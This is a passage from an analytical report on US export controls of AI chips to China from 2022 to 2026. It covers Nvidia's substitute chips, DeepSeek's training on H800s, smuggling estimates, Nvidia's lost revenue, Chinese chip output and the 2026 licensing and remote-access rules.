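In 2025 the government again imposed a license requirement by notifying a company directly instead of publishing a rule. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below the limits in the published rules. On April 9, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government told the company that it needed a license to export the chip to China, to other countries under US arms embargoes, or to companies with headquarters or a parent there. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads and writes its own memory), its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. This time the government cited the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14 it said the requirement would last indefinitely.

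Nvidia expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. AMD, which needed a license for its MI308, expected up to about $800 million, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* reported. Nvidia's 2022 figure of $400 million was potential revenue in one quarter, so the two Nvidia figures are not directly comparable. Still, the 2025 notice was a much bigger financial shock, and it applied to a product that Nvidia had designed to meet the government's limits.

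Speed probably mattered more in 2025 too. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a research group that wanted the H20 restricted, put Chinese orders at more than 1.3 million chips, worth over $16 billion. Many of these chips might have shipped while BIS wrote a public rule.

But in July, after Huang met President Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses, and in August the administration lifted the restriction in return for 15% of the revenue. The defense that a public rule followed the 2022 letters within 42 days is weaker here, because the government reversed the policy instead of moving quickly to a settled public rule.

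The two sides disagree about whether Chinese buyers lost computing power, how much Nvidia and AMD lost, and whether the license requirement sped up Chinese chipmaking. The last question is the hardest to answer, because China was already spending heavily on chips before August 2022 and would have made some progress anyway.

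## What happened to Chinese supply, company sales and Chinese chipmaking

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia responded to the license requirement by selling Chinese customers the A800, which is almost the same as the A100 but has slower links to other chips. The A800 became publicly known in November 2022. It exchanges data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100, according to a distributor's specifications that Euronews (2022) reported. Cutting the link speed was enough to take the chip out of entry 3A090.

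Nvidia said the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter. Even if it meant its own fiscal quarter, which ended in late October, production of the substitute began within about three weeks of the October 7 rule. Nvidia had very likely started work on the chip when it learned from the August letter that link speed was one of the two tests.

Early reports disagreed about whether Nvidia had also slowed the A800's calculations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Chinese A800 GPU's Performance Revealed* relayed a Chinese report that the chip ran at 70% of the A100's speed. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* found that its other main specifications were the same as the A100's or nearly so. HotHardware's account is more plausible, because at 70% speed the chip would score about 3,500 on the rule's measure, well under the limit of 4,800, and Nvidia would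 not have needed to slow the links.

Nvidia then made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. The H800 had slower links, at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, and lower 64-bit speed, which matters for scientific simulation but little for AI, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model. The H100 is about three times as fast as the A100 at 16 bits. Chinese companies could therefore buy, without a license, a chip that calculated much faster than the A100, whose sale the August letters had stopped, although the H800's links were a third slower than the A100's.

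The October 2023 rule restricted chips based on total processing performance, the same product of speed and bit length as before, and performance density, which is that score relative to the chip's area. A slower link therefore no longer kept a chip outside the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the change as closing the gap that Nvidia's modified chips had used. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia told investors in November 2023 to expect a significant fall in sales to China and the other affected destinations. Nvidia had made no such forecast about the A800's first year, so the 2023 rule probably reduced legal supply much more than the 2022 measures did.

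### What DeepSeek did with the slower chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and had to work around the slow links between GPUs. During training it avoided tensor parallelism, a common method that divides a single matrix multiplication among several GPUs. With this method, the GPUs have to combine their partial results repeatedly as data passes through the model, and slow links delay them each time.

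Instead it divided the model's layers into a pipeline of 16 stages and spread the model's "experts", parts that each handle only some of the text, over 64 GPUs in eight servers. The engineers wrote software that let the GPUs keep calculating while data was in transit. Each server also had eight fast network cards, which made up for some of the lost bandwidth inside the server.

V3 is good evidence that the October 2022 limits still let Chinese developers buy chips suitable for training an advanced model. It also suggests that a ban takes time to work, because the H800s were still useful more than a year after the October 2023 rule. It doesn't show that the slower links were harmless, since DeepSeek spent engineering time dealing with them. Measuring the links' full effect would take a similar training run on ordinary H100s.

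### Stockpiles and smuggling

The letters did not affect A100s already in China, and later rules did not take away the A800s and H800s that companies had bought. Buyers could also get restricted chips illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so the figure can combine different chips.) The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power.

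The low end of this range is the firmest, because indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Trade records provide some separate support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* noted in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

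These smuggling estimates provide little information about the first year after the letters, when buyers had a legal substitute and less reason to smuggle. They are evidence that US rules did not keep all of the best chips out of China. They can't show how much the rules reduced China's total supply, because that depends on what Chinese companies would have bought without the rules.

### What Nvidia lost

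Nvidia reported that sales of alternative products in China had "largely offset" the revenue it lost to the restrictions in the quarter that ended in October 2022, according to Jon Peddie Research. DIGITIMES reported total revenue of $5.93 billion and data-center revenue of $3.83 billion. The total matched Nvidia's August forecast, which had included the $400 million of sales at risk.

Nvidia did not say how much of the $400 million "largely" covered. If substitutes had replaced only half of it, the remaining loss would have been about 3% of the quarter's revenue. Data-center revenue grew just 1% from the quarter before, and Nvidia blamed weakness in China. But Chinese demand was weak in general at the time, so the letter did not cause all of that shortfall. Nvidia may also have made less profit per chip on the substitutes, which revenue figures would not show.

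Four years later, the $400 million equals less than eight hours of Nvidia's revenue. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of that, about 28 times as much as in the same quarter of 2022. Nvidia's outlook for the following quarter was $130 billion and assumed no revenue from data-center computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the filing.

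Nvidia survived the loss of most of its Chinese data-center business, but the cost of the 2022 order is hard to estimate because demand for AI chips rose sharply elsewhere soon afterward. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Epoch AI puts Nvidia's data-center revenue at $15.0 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $47.5 billion the next year and $115.3 billion the year after. When Nvidia can sell every chip it can get made, it can sell the chips that don't go to China to other customers, losing little money. That was less true in autumn 2022, before the boom.

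Possible estimates of the cost therefore vary widely. China accounted for about 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the letters, and 25% of its revenue in the latest quarter would be $29 billion. That figure almost certainly overstates lost sales, since it assumes that Chinese demand would have grown as fast as American demand and that Nvidia could have supplied both. It also includes the effects of the 2023 rule, the license requirement of April 2025 and China's own import policy. The $400 million figure is too low, because it covers only one quarter and leaves out any customers who switched permanently to Chinese suppliers.

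The 7.6% fall in Nvidia's shares on September 1, 2022 does not narrow the range much. It is a single day's change in one company's share price, the whole chip sector was falling that day, and investors had to guess at both the later rules and the later demand.

### Biren and the two kinds of control

Biren, a Chinese chip designer, showed its BR100 in August 2022, the month of the letters. On paper, it was a serious competitor to Nvidia's A100. By Biren's own figures, the BR100 had 77 billion transistors, compared with the A100's 54 billion, and the smaller BR104 reached 512 TOPS at 16 bits, compared with 312 for the A100. Tom's Hardware thought the BR100 was essentially two BR104s. Baidu and China Mobile were to be among the first customers. However, many customers' programs already ran on Nvidia's chips, and Biren still had to win software support for its own.

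The August letters should have helped Biren, because they restricted its main foreign competitor but not Biren itself. The October rule hurt Biren, because it relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the rule included controls on foreign-made chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Biren could no longer ship its full-speed chips to China. It therefore could not fully supply the customers it might have gained from the letters, as Allen had expected.

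The timing separates the effects in Biren's case, but they are much harder to separate for Huawei. The limits on Huawei's production began well before the letters to Nvidia and AMD. Huawei had already been on the Entity List for years, and in 2020 BIS restricted foreign factories from using US technology to make chips for it.

### Chinese output in 2025 and 2026

US officials estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. For 2026, the Hudson Institute, a Washington research group, cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's much faster B300 chips. The corresponding estimate for the US was 6.89 million, so Huawei would produce about 1% to 2% as much computing capacity. Hudson also reported that Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The Institute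 for Progress supports tight export controls, but even if its estimates were wrong by a factor of five, the gap would still be very large.

Chinese suppliers had passed 50% of China's AI chip market by July 2026, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). By one estimate, Nvidia held 95% of the market in 2022. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) expected Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, to lead the market for AI servers.

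The figures for market share and output are compatible, because a supplier's share rises when its rival can't sell, even if the supplier makes few chips. Critics of the controls can fairly cite the change in share as evidence that Chinese companies gained customers, and supporters can cite output as evidence that these companies still can't replace what Nvidia would have sold.

Neither figure isolates the effect of the August 2022 letters. For most of the first year, Chinese customers could buy the A800 or H800 and keep using CUDA, so they had little need to switch to Chinese chips. The pressure to switch grew with the October 2023 rule and the 2025 license requirement, and in 2026 Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia chips.

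The limits on chipmaking tools and memory restrict China's production of chips rather than its demand for them. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, and shortages of it have held back Chinese output. But the Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that ChangXin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make this memory, was still not on the Entity List and could buy American tools.

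In 2014, eight years before the license requirement, the Chinese government set a goal of building a world-leading chip industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion that year to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $5.1 billion in 2022 and $4.2 billion in 2024. The rise is strong evidence that China was building up its industry before the AI chip controls. Because the figures leave out American equipment sold through other countries, the later fall is weaker evidence that the limits on chipmaking equipment worked.

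The chip limits appear to have made customers more willing to buy Chinese chips, while the tool and memory limits appear to have kept producers from making enough of them. The letters limited only chips, and further limits followed six weeks later.

### Case-by-case review since January 2026

Under the January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a chip for China qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Although the rule was written around the H200, it also covers less advanced chips. With the makers' figures for the fastest version of each chip, the comparison is:

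| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | about 2,000 |
| AMD MI250 | 5,794 | about 3,200 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 16,000 | about 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 16,000 | 4,800 |
| **Ceiling** | **21,000** | **6,500** |

The chips at the center of the 2022 letters are all under both ceilings. They still need a license, and the exporter has to meet several other conditions:

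- The product was already on sale in the US when the rule came out, and exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Total shipments to China and Macau are no more than half of what US customers have received of that product.
- The sale does not break the rules on military users, and the buyer screens its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.
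- An independent laboratory in the US tests samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance.

The more lenient standard covers only exports from the US to users in China or Macau. Chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore have to enter the US first, where they incur a 25% tariff. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data center in a third country still faces a presumption of denial.

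The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. Far fewer have been delivered. The US approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

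By then the main obstacle was Chinese import approval. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026 under Chinese import licenses (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's US allowance was thought to be as high as 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. AsiaOne reported that several large internet companies had typically received about 10,000 chips each, and that around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval.

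Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 generation to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 2% of its revenue. On November 17 it said it was no longer shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. US policy does not fully explain the low sales in 2026, because the US government had approved many more chips than China let in.

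### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The 2022 measures controlled where chips went, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in foreign data centers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricts this from November 19, 2026. It requires exporters to get a license for advanced AI chips that they know are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

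The threshold is a combined processing performance of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 750 H100s or 2,400 A100s would reach it. A cluster the size of DeepSeek's would be well over it. Splitting the chips between sites does not avoid the rule if the sites work together as one system. Online stores and social media companies can still rent computing power for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show each user.

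The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. This partly closes the third-country route Allen warned about in 2022, but smugglers can move to other countries, and BIS still depends heavily on sellers and data centers to identify their customers.

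Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19 to get a license if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about whether these earlier arrangements were legal are open to challenge. Companies can submit comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.
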